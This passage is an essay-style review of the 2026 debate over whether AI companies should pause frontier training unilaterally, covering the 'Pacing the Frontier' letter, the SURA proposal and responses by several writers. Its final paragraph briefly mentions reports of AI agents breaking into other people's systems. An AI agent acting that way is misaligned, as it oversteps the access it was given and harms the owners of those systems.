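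### The employees' letter and the case for stopping alone

*Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed in July, argued that no company would slow down by itself and asked governments to support tools for slowing AI research. An obvious criticism is that the signers were building the models and had scarce skills, so they could refuse to work on the most dangerous projects without waiting for a treaty. A company may be able to replace a lone researcher who refuses, but it would find a large group much harder to replace. OpenAI's two-week pause, announced three weeks after the letter, showed that one company could stop some frontier training without disaster, though not that it could stop for a year.

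A more radical version of this criticism acquired a name in the autumn: SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Its supporters want people who think their company is building something that could destroy the world to stop at once and tell the public why. The blogger Scott Alexander opposed this in *Against SURA*. He would prefer a global pause, but if that fails, he wants the more careful companies to build up a lead and then spend it on safety. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees with him. Precautions are expensive, Decker argues, and only a company that is ahead can afford them. If the leaders stopped, companies behind them would catch up and take greater risks. (An AI company sponsored Decker's post, though he says that his views are independent.)

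In *Contra Scott on SURA* (vitalik.eth.limo, 2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, objects that any company can use the argument for racing now in order to be careful later. Each sees itself as the responsible one and speeds up to stay ahead of the others. He thinks people should follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them, and that this one fails the test. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers it wrong to make the longer waits that Amodei recommends, of 60 to 90 days, depend on what rivals do. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it.

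In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a less drastic plan in which one company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller experiments, and move the staff to alignment work and products. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, invite others to join, and resume if they did not. This resembles Osgood's method for governments in an arms race. Irving also disputes the common view that a company would be more willing to promise to pause if others did than to pause alone, because keeping such a promise would require acting on ambiguous evidence about rivals, which companies rarely do.

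Supporters also value a unilateral pause as a warning. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people who leave the major laboratories and raise the alarm have an effect. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious about negotiating.

The events of 2026 are an imperfect test of this idea, because none of the pauses was the open-ended stop that SURA's supporters want. OpenAI's pauses attracted wide attention, but they came with reports of agents breaking into other people's systems, which would have caused alarm anyway. Anthropic's delay came with no incident or newly published evidence of danger, so it gave outsiders little reason to revise their view of the risk. The jump in the company's share price suggests that investors did not take the delay as a warning. A company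 that wants its pause to frighten others into stopping will probably have to show them evidence of the danger.
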